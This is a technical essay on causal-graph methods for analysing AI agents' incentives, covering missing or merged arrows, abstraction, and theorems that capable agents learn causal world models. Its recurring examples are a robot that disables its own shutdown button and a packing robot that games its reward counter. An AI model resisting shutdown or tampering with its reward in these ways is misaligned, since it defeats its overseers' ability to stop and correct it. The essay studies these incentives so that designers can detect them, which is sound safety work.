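When the right structure is uncertain, Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several possible structures. A cautious designer can instead draw one graph with every arrow they can't rule out, as long as it has no loops. This is quicker but more pessimistic. If one structure has an arrow from Decision to X and another has an arrow from X to Utility, the combined graph has a path from Decision through X to Utility, even if neither structure has it. With enough arrows, every variable passes the path test and the designer learns nothing from it.

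### A missing arrow can hide an incentive

Everitt and colleagues apply the path test to a question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers. Giving an answer can make it true, for instance if a prediction of bankruptcy scares off a company's investors. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the world.

They also analyse Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle. A coin toss decides between two modes. In the first, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. In the second, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later sets the reward by comparing the answer with what happened. The first mode has no arrow into the reward, and the second has no arrow from the answer to the world, so neither has a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward.

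Suppose the scoring machine saves the unread answers in a file, and a trader finds the file. The diagram for the second mode is then missing an arrow from the answer to the world, so the path test wrongly rules out the incentive.

*Agent Incentives* proposes a similar redesign for a content recommender, which would earn reward for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user instead of for real clicks. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. But according to the paper, the model must predict the original user's clicks. If the model reflects the effects of earlier posts on people's opinions, there is again a path from opinions to reward.

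Missing arrows can hide response incentives too. The same paper considers a program that predicts students' grades from their gender and high school. In its example, gender has no effect on grades, so an optimal predictor can ignore it. If the designers were wrong about that, the predictor would have an incentive to use gender, and their graph would miss that incentive.

Data from normal operation may not reveal the mistake. *Agent Incentives* gives two diagrams, one with an arrow from X to utility and one without, that imply the same joint probabilities under every policy. Only the first admits an instrumental control incentive on X. The robot provides a simple case if the human always presses the button, because it then finishes its task exactly when it has disabled the button. Two graphs fit everything it does:

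- Decision → Shutdown → Task
- Shutdown ← Decision → Task

To tell them apart, somebody has to change Shutdown separately, for example by cutting the power after the robot has disabled the button.

A reversed arrow is a missing arrow plus an extra one, so it can hide a real incentive or add a false one. If the designer draws Task → Shutdown instead of Shutdown → Task, the control incentive on Shutdown disappears from the graph. The paper also gives an example in which reversing one arrow hides a response incentive, again without changing the joint probabilities.

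Whether a designer can treat an influence as negligible and leave out its arrow depends on the stakes. Suppose that distracting the human lowers the probability that the human presses the button from 0.20 to 0.19. For a robot that leaves the button alone, the distraction is worth 0.1 if a finished task is worth 10, and 10 if a finished task is worth 1,000.

The number of wrong arrows is therefore a poor measure of how misleading a graph is. For someone trying to rule out an incentive, one missing arrow may do more harm than ten extra ones. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) criticise the structural Hamming distance, a standard measure that counts wrong arrows, because it does not compare the two graphs' predictions about interventions.

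### Mistakes about what the agent observes

Wrongly adding an arrow into the decision can lead the designer to false conclusions, because the designer then thinks the agent observes something it doesn't. The earlier argument relied on a variable being free to ignore a parent, but the designer assumes the agent will make the best use of everything it sees. If the agent doesn't see the variable, it can't follow the policy the designer expects, and may depend on other observations instead.

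Suppose the human presses the button on exactly the days marked in a schedule, which are 20 per cent of all days. The robot reads the schedule. The designer believes that it also has a camera that shows the press coming, but the camera is unplugged. The designer's graph contains these arrows:

- Schedule → Press → Shutdown → Task → Utility
- Schedule → Decision
- Press → Decision (wrong)

The designer assumes the robot can foresee the button press, which would make the schedule redundant, and so concludes that reading the schedule has no value to the robot. In fact, the schedule is the robot's only information. By disabling the button only on marked days, the robot raises its expected utility from 9 to 9.8.

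This mistake hides the schedule's value of information but not the response incentive on it, because the designer's graph still has the path Schedule → Press → Decision. The response incentive disappears if the robot reads a copy of the schedule, which has no influence on the human:

- Schedule → Copy → Decision

The copy looks redundant for the same reason, so the designer removes the arrow from Copy to Decision, as the test for response incentives requires. This leaves no path from Copy to Decision, and the designer concludes that an optimal robot need not respond to changes in the copy. In fact, anyone who can edit the copy can make the robot disable the button by adding a mark, or make it leave the button alone by erasing one.

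Overlooking a real observation also causes errors. If the camera works but the designer doesn't know it, they miss the response incentive on Press and expect the robot to depend on the copy. The test for value of information gives some warning, because it shows that the robot would gain from knowing about the press in advance. Everitt and colleagues point out that when a model only approximates reality, an agent may find a way to observe such a variable, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

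When the agent makes only one decision, none of these mistakes affects the path test for control. A path that leaves the decision can't return to it in a graph without loops, so arrows into the decision don't matter. With several decisions, they can matter, because a path can run through what the agent observes before a later decision, as it did for the agent that protected its reward function to control its own future actions.

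### Dropping variables

A designer can coarsen the graph by dropping Shutdown and joining its parents directly to its child. Decision → Shutdown → Task then becomes Decision → Task, and Press → Shutdown → Task becomes Press → Task. A directed path connects two of the remaining variables exactly when one did before. Task still passes the control test and Press still fails it, but the graph no longer gives any result for Shutdown. This is the graph of the experienced robot, which disabled the button without knowing what it was for.

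Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, prove two theorems about when a modeller can drop variables without changing the model's predictions about the others. One theorem covers variables that have no children, such as Lamp. The other covers variables that nobody intervenes on, in a model without loops. The designer has dropped Shutdown, so the shorter graph gives the right completion rates only until somebody cuts the power, which is an intervention on Shutdown.

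Dropping a common cause does more damage. If the designer leaves out Schedule, nothing connects Copy with Press, so the copy looks irrelevant even though it is worth 0.8 to a robot without a camera. The control tests don't change, because the decision can't influence Schedule and so no path from the decision runs through it.

Rubenstein and colleagues note that dropping a common cause generally leaves its children with dependent random factors. Their theorem allows this, but the models in *Agent Incentives* require independent random factors, so that paper's information tests do not cover the reduced graph. The proof of the control test still works because it compares two decisions with all random factors fixed, whether or not those factors are independent.

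A designer can avoid the problem by keeping a node for the shared cause, even without knowing what that cause is. The same applies to an intermediate variable with several children, since it is their common cause.

### Merging variables

Suppose the designer merges Lamp and Press into one variable, Panel. The robot can darken the lamp, and a press affects the robot's utility, so the merged graph contains the path Decision → Panel → Shutdown → Task → Utility. Under the control test, Panel has a possible incentive, although neither Lamp nor Press has one.

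Merging variables can't hide a control incentive as long as the merged graph keeps an arrow wherever one of the group's members had one, because each path through a member then becomes a path through the group. So if the group fails the test for a control incentive, every member fails it too. When the group passes, the designer still doesn't know which member is responsible, or whether any is.

In a cluster graph, each node stands for a group of variables. *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams* (2021) defines "transit clusters", groups for which any path through the merged variable corresponds to a path in the original graph. Lamp and Press do not form a transit cluster, but Shutdown and Task do, because influence enters through Shutdown and leaves through Task.

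Information tests also remain valid after merging if the merged graph has no loops and the agent observes all or none of the variables in each merged group. If the robot sees only the human's left hand but the designer merges both hands into one observed variable, the designer has again assumed an observation that the robot lacks.

Merging can also create a loop. Suppose the human becomes impatient when the robot shuts down, so the graph is Press → Shutdown → Impatience. If the designer merges Press and Impatience into Human, the merged graph has arrows in both directions between Human and Shutdown. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) explains that the usual theory of cluster graphs excludes such groupings, and extends d-separation to cover them.

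The loop also causes a false alarm, because the graph now has a route from Decision to Human and another from Human to Utility. One way to check it is a brute-force method described in *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles* (2025), which studies the related question of whether observational data determine the effect of one group of variables on another. The analyst lists every detailed graph compatible with the cluster graph and accepts an answer only if it is the same in all of them.

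In this example, a path from Decision through Human to Utility would have to pass through Shutdown twice. Shutdown is a single variable and the detailed graph has no loops, so no compatible detailed graph contains such a path, and the designer can dismiss the apparent incentive. If Shutdown covered several days, impatience today could influence a press tomorrow, and the incentive might be real.

Group size also matters in *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in a C-DMG over ADMGs* (2025), which gives an example with two groups of one variable and one group of two. According to the general test, observational data do not determine one effect, although they do determine it in both of the detailed graphs that fit the grouped graph.

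### Exact abstraction

The graph tests show which incentives are possible. To find out whether a coarse model gives the right answer about an actual incentive, the designer also has to compare its numbers with those of the detailed model. Let τ be a function that turns each detailed state into a coarse one, and ω a function that does the same for interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model Y an exact transformation of the detailed model X if

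$$\tau\left(P_X^{do(i)}\right) = P_Y^{do(\omega(i))}$$

for every intervention i on a chosen list. In other words, the analyst gets the same probabilities by intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result as by intervening directly in the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must have a detailed counterpart. If one detailed intervention extends another, the coarse versions must be related in the same way.

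Total cholesterol is an example of a badly merged variable. According to current medical consensus, LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on the heart. Early experiments on total cholesterol therefore produced contradictory results. A program that recommended diets would have reason to raise HDL and lower LDL, but a graph with only the total could not show this.

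Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is too weak a requirement, partly because whether a transformation is exact depends so much on the list of interventions. For example, one model may have a switch that controls a second switch, while another model has the two switches independent. If the first model's list contains only settings of the first switch, and the second model's list contains only settings of both switches to the same position, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though only the first has a causal path between the switches. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives another case where the coarse model loses a causal link and the transformation still counts as exact.

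Beckers and Halpern propose a series of stricter definitions:

- In an abstraction, τ itself determines which coarse intervention corresponds to each detailed one. The two models must agree for every setting of the random factors, not just in their probabilities.
- A strong abstraction also gives a meaning to every possible intervention on the coarse variables.
- In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable also summarises its own separate group of detailed variables.

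They show why the second requirement matters with a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels. One coarse variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels, so nobody can set its count to zero. The two counts therefore form an abstraction that isn't strong.

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. Constructive abstractions are the closest of the three to cluster graphs, and *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) works out the connection.

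A constructive abstraction preserves instrumental control incentives on its merged variables if it leaves the decision, the agent's observations and the utility unchanged. The detailed and abstract models agree for every setting of the random factors, so setting a whole group of detailed variables to the values they would have had under another decision gives the same utility as setting the merged variable to its corresponding value. The agent's ordinary expected utility is also the same in both models, so the incentive exists in both or in neither.

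Exact transformation guarantees less. It compares only the probabilities that result from interventions, and Rubenstein and colleagues leave counterfactuals for later research.

### Approximate abstraction

Useful coarse models are rarely exact. Beckers and colleagues measure the error by the largest gap between the two ways of reaching a coarse prediction. The coarse model $M_H$ is an α-approximate abstraction of the detailed model $M_L$ if

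$$d\left(\tau(M_L(u,i)),\; M_H(\tau_U(u),\omega(i))\right) \le \alpha$$

for every allowed intervention i and every setting u of the random factors, where $\tau_U$ translates the random factors in the most favourable way. The modeller chooses the distance d, and may give no weight to variables that don't matter for the purpose. In a probabilistic version, the error is an average over the random factors but still the worst case over interventions.

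For incentives, the distance has to include errors in utility. Suppose the coarse model's expected utility $\hat V$ is within α of the true value V for every action. If â is the best action according to the coarse model and a\* is really the best, then

$$V(\hat a) \ge \hat V(\hat a) - \alpha \ge \hat V(a^*) - \alpha \ge V(a^*) - 2\alpha.$$

The agent that uses the coarse model loses at most 2α. The original robot's two actions are worth 8 and 9, so any coarse model with errors below 0.5 still leads it to disable the button.

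Conclusions that rule out an incentive become weaker. If utility doesn't depend on X in the coarse model, the two sides of the incentive's definition are equal in that model. In the detailed model they can differ, but by at most 2α if the error bound also covers interventions on X. The designer can then conclude that any incentive is small, but not that there is none. A small incentive can still decide what the agent does when two actions are almost equally good.

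Another difficulty is that one coarse intervention may correspond to many detailed ones. Beckers and colleagues give the example of heating a room to 70°F. In principle, this could mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but heaters don't work like that. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the modeller weight the detailed interventions by how likely they are.

That is sensible for heaters but risky for an agent that searches for the most rewarding action. A model of how robots usually get their cameras to register ten boxes will give almost no weight to holding a picture of ten boxes up to the camera. But a capable robot may choose to do this every time if it takes less effort.

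### What a coarse model has to preserve

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) simplifies decision problems directly. It starts from a property the user cares about and groups together states that satisfy or violate it for the same reasons. On several standard benchmarks, the resulting small models were enough to compute near-optimal policies for the original problem. They often carried over to larger versions.

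A model that yields good policies may not show the agent's incentives. For example, the experienced robot's graph yields the optimal policy but doesn't show whether the robot has an incentive on Shutdown.

A claim about an instrumental control incentive on X carries over to a coarse model if the model preserves how each available action affects utility, given what the agent observes, and still allows X to be changed separately from everything else, with the same effect on utility. The first condition matters because the effects of actions on utility determine which policies are optimal. The second fails if X shares a node or pixels with other variables, because the decision then cannot act through X alone, even in the thought experiment with two copies of the decision.

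For claims about information, the coarse model must also preserve which variables the agent observes and how they are correlated with whatever affects the agent's utility.

The table shows which conclusions survive each kind of difference between the designer's graph and the correct one. If a graph has several mistakes, a conclusion is safe only if it survives all of them together. "Derived" marks results that follow from the arguments above rather than from a published theorem or example.

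| Designer's graph | "No control incentive" still holds | "Control incentive possible" still holds | "No value of information" and "no response incentive" still hold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra arrow, not into the decision | Yes | No | Yes | Derived |
| Missing arrow, not into the decision | No | Yes | No | Control: published example. Information: derived |
| Reversed arrow, not into the decision | No | No | No | Control: derived. Response: published example |
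| Observation wrongly assumed | Yes | Yes | No | Derived |
| Observation overlooked | Yes | Yes | No | Derived |
| Childless chance variable dropped | Yes, for the rest | Yes, for the rest | Yes, for the rest | Predictions: published theorem. Incentives: derived |
| Intermediate variable dropped | Yes, for the rest | Yes, for the rest | Yes, for the rest, if it was unobserved and had one child | Predictions: published theorem. Incentives: derived |
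| Common cause dropped | Yes, for the rest | Yes, for the rest | No | Derived |
| Variables merged, no loop | Yes, for the group and its members | No | Yes, if the agent observes all or none of each group | Control: derived. Information: published theory of cluster graphs |
| Variables merged, creating a loop | Yes, for the group and its members | No | The ordinary test does not apply | Control: derived. Information: published extension of d-separation |

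## When capable agents must learn the true causal structure

If an engineer disconnects the shutdown button, the experienced robot keeps disabling it and loses 1 each time with no benefit. An agent that avoids such mistakes however its surroundings change seems to need the true causal structure. If so, the agent's graph should approach the true one as the agent improves. A designer whose own graph is correct could then predict the agent's incentives from the environment alone. Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems that make this argument precise. How much each theorem helps a designer depends on what it requires of a competent agent.

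### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

An agent that keeps its utility high despite disturbances must know how utility depends on its direct causes. It must also know what affects those causes, and so on for everything upstream. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives this as the intuition behind a theorem in Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). People had long cited the 1970 "good regulator theorem" for a similar claim, but a controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy that theorem.

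Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision. An analyst knows the agent's utility function and has a list of the relevant chance variables, including all their common causes. The analyst changes the environment through local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or reversing it. The analyst can also mix interventions, applying one with probability q and another otherwise. The agent knows which mixture is in force but can't practise in the changed environment.

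The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best in every environment, since an agent with such a policy would have nothing to learn, and that the decision does not affect utility by changing the environment. If the agent then chooses optimally after every such change, the analyst can use its choices to work out the complete causal graph of the variables that influence utility, including all the probabilities. The only exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how widely utility varies but not its average.

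Suppose a scheduling program decides each morning whether to order a van to collect the shutdown robot's work. Ordering the van is worth 1 if the robot finishes and −1 if it doesn't, and not ordering is worth 0. The robot doesn't interfere with its shutdown button, but the button is unreliable, so the robot still finishes with probability p after a press. The analyst wants to find p.

The analyst tells the program that the human will press the button with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will make sure that the task gets finished. The expected value of ordering the van is

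$$q(2p-1) + (1-q).$$

If p is really 0.1, the program orders the van until q passes 5/9, where this expression is zero. The analyst observes the switch at q = 5/9 and calculates p = 1 − 1/(2q) = 0.1.

A similar mixture shows that without a press the robot always finishes, so presses affect the task. To test whether the effect is direct, the analyst repeats the comparison with Shutdown held fixed. A press now makes no difference, so there is no arrow from Press to Task. The analyst works backwards in this way from utility to its causes and then to their causes, and can recover the whole chain from Press to Task using only the program's yes-or-no choices about a van.

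### Imperfect agents and missing arrows

Richens and Everitt also cover agents that make mistakes, which they measure by regret, the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. If the scheduling program has regret of up to 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.50 and q = 0.61, and the analyst's estimate of p may be anywhere from 0 to 0.18. In general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. They also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

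The graph recovered from an imperfect agent contains no false arrows, but it may be missing weak ones. For a designer who wants to rule out incentives, missing arrows are more dangerous than false ones.

To test the method, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments, each with a choice between two options and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. Their algorithm was given the correct variables and the utility function but otherwise saw only the agent's choices. When the agent's regret could be up to 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the options, the algorithm still identified the direction of causation in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test covered only very small environments.

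The theorem shows that an agent needs causal knowledge to be robust, but not that training will provide it. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent with data from only one environment often can't tell which way a causal arrow points, and so can't adapt to every change. A designer therefore can't conclude from good performance in the training environment that the agent has learned the true graph.

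### Tasks in which the decision changes the environment

The 2024 theorem excludes mediated decision tasks, in which the decision affects utility by changing the environment. The program's task is unmediated, because ordering a van doesn't affect whether the robot finishes. But instrumental control incentives arise only in mediated tasks, so the theorem doesn't cover any task in which an agent has such an incentive. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to mediated tasks, because they had used the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs.

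*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) shows how to apply the earlier method when the agent's decision might influence the outcome. In the paper's example, a decision D influences X, and the analyst wants to know whether X influences Y. The agent gets a utility of 1 if D matches Y and 0 otherwise. (The paper prints the utility as "D AND Y", but its numbers fit matching.) If the analyst fixes X at 0, D can no longer influence Y, so the earlier method works.

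When X is set to 0, Y is 0 with probability 0.7, so the agent chooses D = 0. The analyst then sets X to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 1. Choosing 0 yields 0.7q and choosing 1 yields 0.3q + (1 − q), so the agent switches at q = 5/7. The analyst can calculate the 0.7 from this switching point. When X is set to 1, the same procedure gives a probability of 0.1 that Y is 0. The two probabilities differ, so X influences Y.

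The algorithm applies this step to one variable after another, working back from utility, but it skips the variables that the decision affects directly. The analyst has to specify those variables in advance, and the algorithm doesn't recover how the decision affects them. For the shutdown robot, the algorithm recovers only the arrow from Shutdown to Task. The analyst has to supply the arrow from Decision to Shutdown, even though a designer would want to find out whether the robot knows that it can affect its own shutdown.

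The robot's choices can provide some of this information in another way. The robot starts to disable the button when the press probability passes 0.1, but if disabling worked only half the time, it would start at 0.2. A robot that adapts correctly to changes in the press probability must therefore have an accurate estimate of how well disabling works, although it may represent this only as an effect on its completion rate.

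This short paper assumes optimal policies and only sketches the proof. The later conference paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proves that agents able to adapt to such changes must have learned the causal model, even if their actions change the environment. It also applies the result to sequences of decisions by agents that see only part of their environment.

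### Agents that can pursue many goals

Competence can require a world model even when the environment doesn't change. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its probability of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability for that goal.

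The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose the analyst wants to know how often action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent has to try this N times, and its first move commits it to one of two results: s′ follows at most k times, or more than k times. The agent can't influence how often s′ follows, so its first move shows which result it treats as more likely. As the analyst raises k from zero, a perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at the median number of successes, which is close to N times the true probability. A goal with N tries has a depth of 2N + 1.

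If P is the true transition probability and P̂ the analyst's estimate from the agent's policy, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error falls as goals become longer, even for an agent that fails most of the time. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent for long tasks must learn a world model, whether or not its designers include one.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. For a transition of probability 0.01, a goal depth of 50 and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is

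$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{49 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.021.$$

The permitted error is twice the event's probability, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. A goal of depth 50 has room for 24 tries, and the event never occurs in 79 per cent of such series. An agent that considered it impossible would therefore choose correctly in every one of these bets. Its mistake would first make it exceed the permitted failure rate at 75 tries, a depth of 151. The analyst would need goals about 22,000 sub-goals deep to reduce the permitted error to 0.001.

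Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents need not learn every rare transition. Other goals could still require the agent to know about this one. For example, an agent choosing between two unlikely ways of bringing the event about could do badly if it thought one of them was impossible.

The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the shortest training to 0.034 for the longest. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the method still worked reasonably well. The agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that an analyst can recover a model from behaviour but doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model acquire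 one.

### Short-sighted agents and simultaneous causes

A second theorem in the same paper concerns myopic agents, whose goals must all be met at the next step. The analyst can learn nothing about how likely any transition is from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the outcome it wants. If all actions have the same effects, for example, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. A myopic agent can therefore pursue its goals optimally without a world model, although it may still have learned one.

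Even for long goals, the recovered model contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. Richens and colleagues note that the probability of the next state doesn't reveal which of two variables in that state causes the other. Suppose the robot's state records Shutdown and Task at the same moment. The same model could predict both perfectly whether shutdown stops the task or task failure causes shutdown. The robot could pursue any goal well with either graph until somebody changed one of the variables separately.

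### Average performance and hidden facts

An agent that sees only part of its environment has to remember things that are no longer in view. Richens and colleagues left open what such an agent must learn. Nayebi (2026) addresses this question in *What Capable Agents Must Know* with results he calls selection theorems. The theorems also cover agents that choose at random, and they require only that an agent's average regret over a set of tests be low.

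In each test, the agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to a given observation. If the better bet has at least a 0.8 chance of success in every test, and the agent's average success is within 5 per cent of the best possible, the agent can make the wrong bet at most about 7 per cent of the time.

Suppose a robot sees the same room twice, once after watching an engineer connect the button and once after watching the engineer disconnect it. Pressing the button would stop the robot with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A robot that has forgotten what the engineer did must make the same bet both times about whether a press would stop it, so its average success rate is 44 per cent below the best possible rate. If it does much better than that, its memory must differ between the two cases.

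The average can also hide this kind of ignorance. If only one test in a hundred concerns the button and the robot is perfect at the rest, its forgetfulness lowers its overall performance by less than half a per cent. Nayebi stresses that what an agent must represent depends on its tasks, and that no theorem can prove it must distinguish situations those tasks never test.

He also proves that a complete model of what each action leads to doesn't in general determine what would have happened on the same occasion after a different action. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses such a counterfactual, so arrows recovered from an agent's behaviour may be enough for the path test but not to establish that an incentive is present.

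### What an agent can leave out at no cost

Reinforcement learning has a name for models that are wrong in ways that don't affect planning. Under the value-equivalence principle, a model only has to be right about the policies the agent considers and the values it gives to future states. A learned model m̂ is value-equivalent to the true model m if

$$E_{\hat m}^{\pi}[R + \gamma v(S') \mid s] = E_{m}^{\pi}[R + \gamma v(S') \mid s]$$

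for every state s, every policy π in a chosen set, and every value function v in another. Here R is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor.

The original robot could use a model in which nobody ever shuts it down. In this model, leaving the button alone makes the robot work more slowly, so it always earns 8 instead of 10, and disabling the button restores its speed. The model is wrong about shutdown, but it gives the correct expected utilities, 8 for leaving the button alone and 9 for disabling it. A robot that used this model would disable the button to work faster, and its mistake would not lower its expected utility.

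More tasks leave less room for such errors. Suppose that in some tasks, the robot gets a reward of 1 for completing at least half its work, and nothing for less. If it leaves the button alone, its true chance of getting the reward is 0.8, but the false model predicts 1. If the chosen sets contained every policy and every possible value function, only the true transition probabilities would give correct predictions for all of them.

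Even then, the model would be correct only about the states that the value functions distinguish. If none of its tasks depends on whether it stopped because of a press or a flat battery, the robot can treat the two as one event. Similarly, the packing robot lost nothing by using a single variable for boxes and reward while the counter worked.

### Do the premises hold for permanent shutdown?

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if the agent can be shut down permanently. The proof relies on repeated tries, and a robot that has shut down for good can't try again. If people always restart the robot, the assumption may hold, but then the shutdown isn't permanent. Nayebi makes the same assumption for agents that see the full state. His bets for agents with a partial view don't need it, because they don't require the agent to return to where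 it started.

Long goals give the robot a reason to avoid shutdown even where the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose it faces a 1 per cent risk of permanent shutdown during each sub-goal and could remove the risk by disabling the button. If it leaves the button alone, it completes 50 sub-goals only about 60 per cent of the time. If its permitted failure rate is 0.1, it can ignore the risk for at most ten sub-goals. After that, it has to disable the button or protect itself in some other way. To disable the button, it only needs to know, as the experienced robot does, that this helps it finish, so it doesn't need a variable for shutdown.

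Some agents that are highly capable in the ordinary sense also don't meet the low-regret requirement. A Q-learning robot may do everything else well, but it doesn't adapt when people start overriding its actions more or less often, so the theorems don't imply that it has learned how overrides work.

### Causes of utility, and which utility

The 2024 theorem guarantees recovery only of the variables that influence utility. This limit doesn't affect the path test, since other variables can't carry a control incentive, but it matters for side effects. A robot can be perfectly robust and still have no representation of the lamp it darkens, or of any harm that doesn't affect its utility.

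If the packing robot's utility is the number in the log, it depends on both the boxes and the counter. Suppose packing also subtracts 1 from that utility, and somebody jams the counter so that it always logs 10. The best policy is now to stop packing. A robot that has only learned that packing leads to success will keep packing and lose 1. To adapt to every change in the boxes and the counter, the robot has to distinguish between them.

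But the theorem assumes the utility function is known, and this robot's is in dispute. Before the counter jams, a robot whose goal is packed boxes and one whose goal is a high count would both have zero regret under either utility function. After it jams, the first should keep packing and the second should stop. An analyst who doesn't know which goal the robot has can't tell which response is competent, so they can't use the theorem to identify the goal.

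### Who chooses the variables?

The shifts in the 2024 theorem are changes to variables on the analyst's list. Shutdown is in the recovered model because the analyst listed it and required the agent to respond well to changes in it. The experienced robot fails that requirement when the engineer disconnects the button, but its regret is only 1. An analyst who tolerates a regret of 1, or never considers that change, has no reason to conclude that the robot represents shutdown separately.

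An analyst also can't use the theorem to discover a variable they left out, such as the way to run arbitrary code in Super Mario. Richens and Everitt say that a suitable list of variables, including all the common causes, always exists, but the designer may not have it. They also note that some changes don't fit their framework, including changes to the set of variables.

Telling the agent about each change in the analyst's own terms might seem to give away part of the answer. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that can adapt without being told about a change can also ignore what it is told, so the theorem still applies. This seems a good answer to the worry about telling the agent, but it doesn't address the choice of variables, which the analyst still uses to define the changes the agent must adapt to.

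### A model in the policy and a model in use

An analyst may be able to recover a model that the agent never uses. A robot could consist of an enormous table that lists the best action for every combination of observation and environmental change. By the 2024 theorem or its extension, an analyst could work out a causal graph from the table, including Shutdown if it was on the list. Yet the robot only looks up entries, without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a model but make no claim about whether the agent plans with it.

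The difference doesn't affect predictions of what the robot will do after the listed changes, because the table gives the same actions as a robot that reasons about shutdown. But it matters to a designer who wants to change how the agent makes decisions. For example, a path-specific objective requires a separate variable for the counter in the model that the agent computes with. The table has no such variable, even if an analyst could recover one from it.

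Nayebi gives conditions under which two agents divide situations the same way. Both must have almost no regret on the same tests, the tests must reveal every difference that matters to a clear bet, and neither may remember distinctions it doesn't need. Their memories then match except for the labels. A designer who draws a graph for safety analysis has in mind different tests from the ones that shaped the agent, and a large neural network may keep many distinctions that its tasks never required.

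Richens and Everitt still suggest that designers could extract a causal graph of the environment from a sufficiently capable agent. Methods for analysing incentives and intentions need a correct graph, which is often hard to obtain. The extracted graph would help designers correct their own, but it would not show how the agent itself divides the world. Recovering the agent's beliefs from its policy requires different assumptions.

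## Inferring the agent's graph from behaviour and internals

The world-model theorems concern agents that do well across many environments or goals. A designer is more likely to have records of an agent in only one environment, and to want to know what it believes and what it will do in a new one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how far such records narrow down the agent's choices in a new environment, and found that they often do so very little. To learn more, an analyst needs stronger assumptions, control over what the agent learns, or access to its internals.

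### What an observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility in a causal model of its own. The observer can't see that model but has complete records of the agent's decisions, the variables around them and the utility that followed. A grounded agent is one whose model gives the right probabilities for the results of each decision in the environment where the observer watched it:

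$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d.$$

Here V stands for all the variables, $P_d$ is their true distribution when the agent takes decision d, and $\hat P_d$ is their distribution in the agent's model. Grounding is a reasonable assumption about an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment and tried every decision many times. Such an agent can still be wrong about which variables cause which.

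Suppose somebody fixes a variable Z at the value z, and the agent knows this. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative in every model that fits the records. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

Let utility U lie between 0 and 1. For an agent that observes nothing before it chooses, the paper's first theorem is that the observer can rule out decision d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

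$$E_{P_d}[U \mid z]\,P_d(z) - \Big(E_{P_{d^*}}[U \mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\Big) > 0.$$

The left-hand side is the lowest possible value of the agent's preference gap, which is the expected utility it attributes to d in the new situation minus what it attributes to d\*. The records show how a decision works out at Z = z only for the occasions when Z had that value anyway. For all other occasions, the formula assigns d the lowest utility, 0, and d\* the highest, 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that a grounded agent could hold such beliefs, so no analysis of the same records could give a tighter bound. Therefore, if Z has the value z less than half the time under every decision, the observer can't rule anything out.

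Suppose an engineer disconnects the original robot's shutdown button from the power supply, making shutdown impossible. The records show that the robot gets 9 whenever it disables the button. When it leaves the button alone, it gets 10 in the 80 per cent of cases without a shutdown. The records don't show what it would have got in the other 20 per cent if pressing the button had not shut it down.

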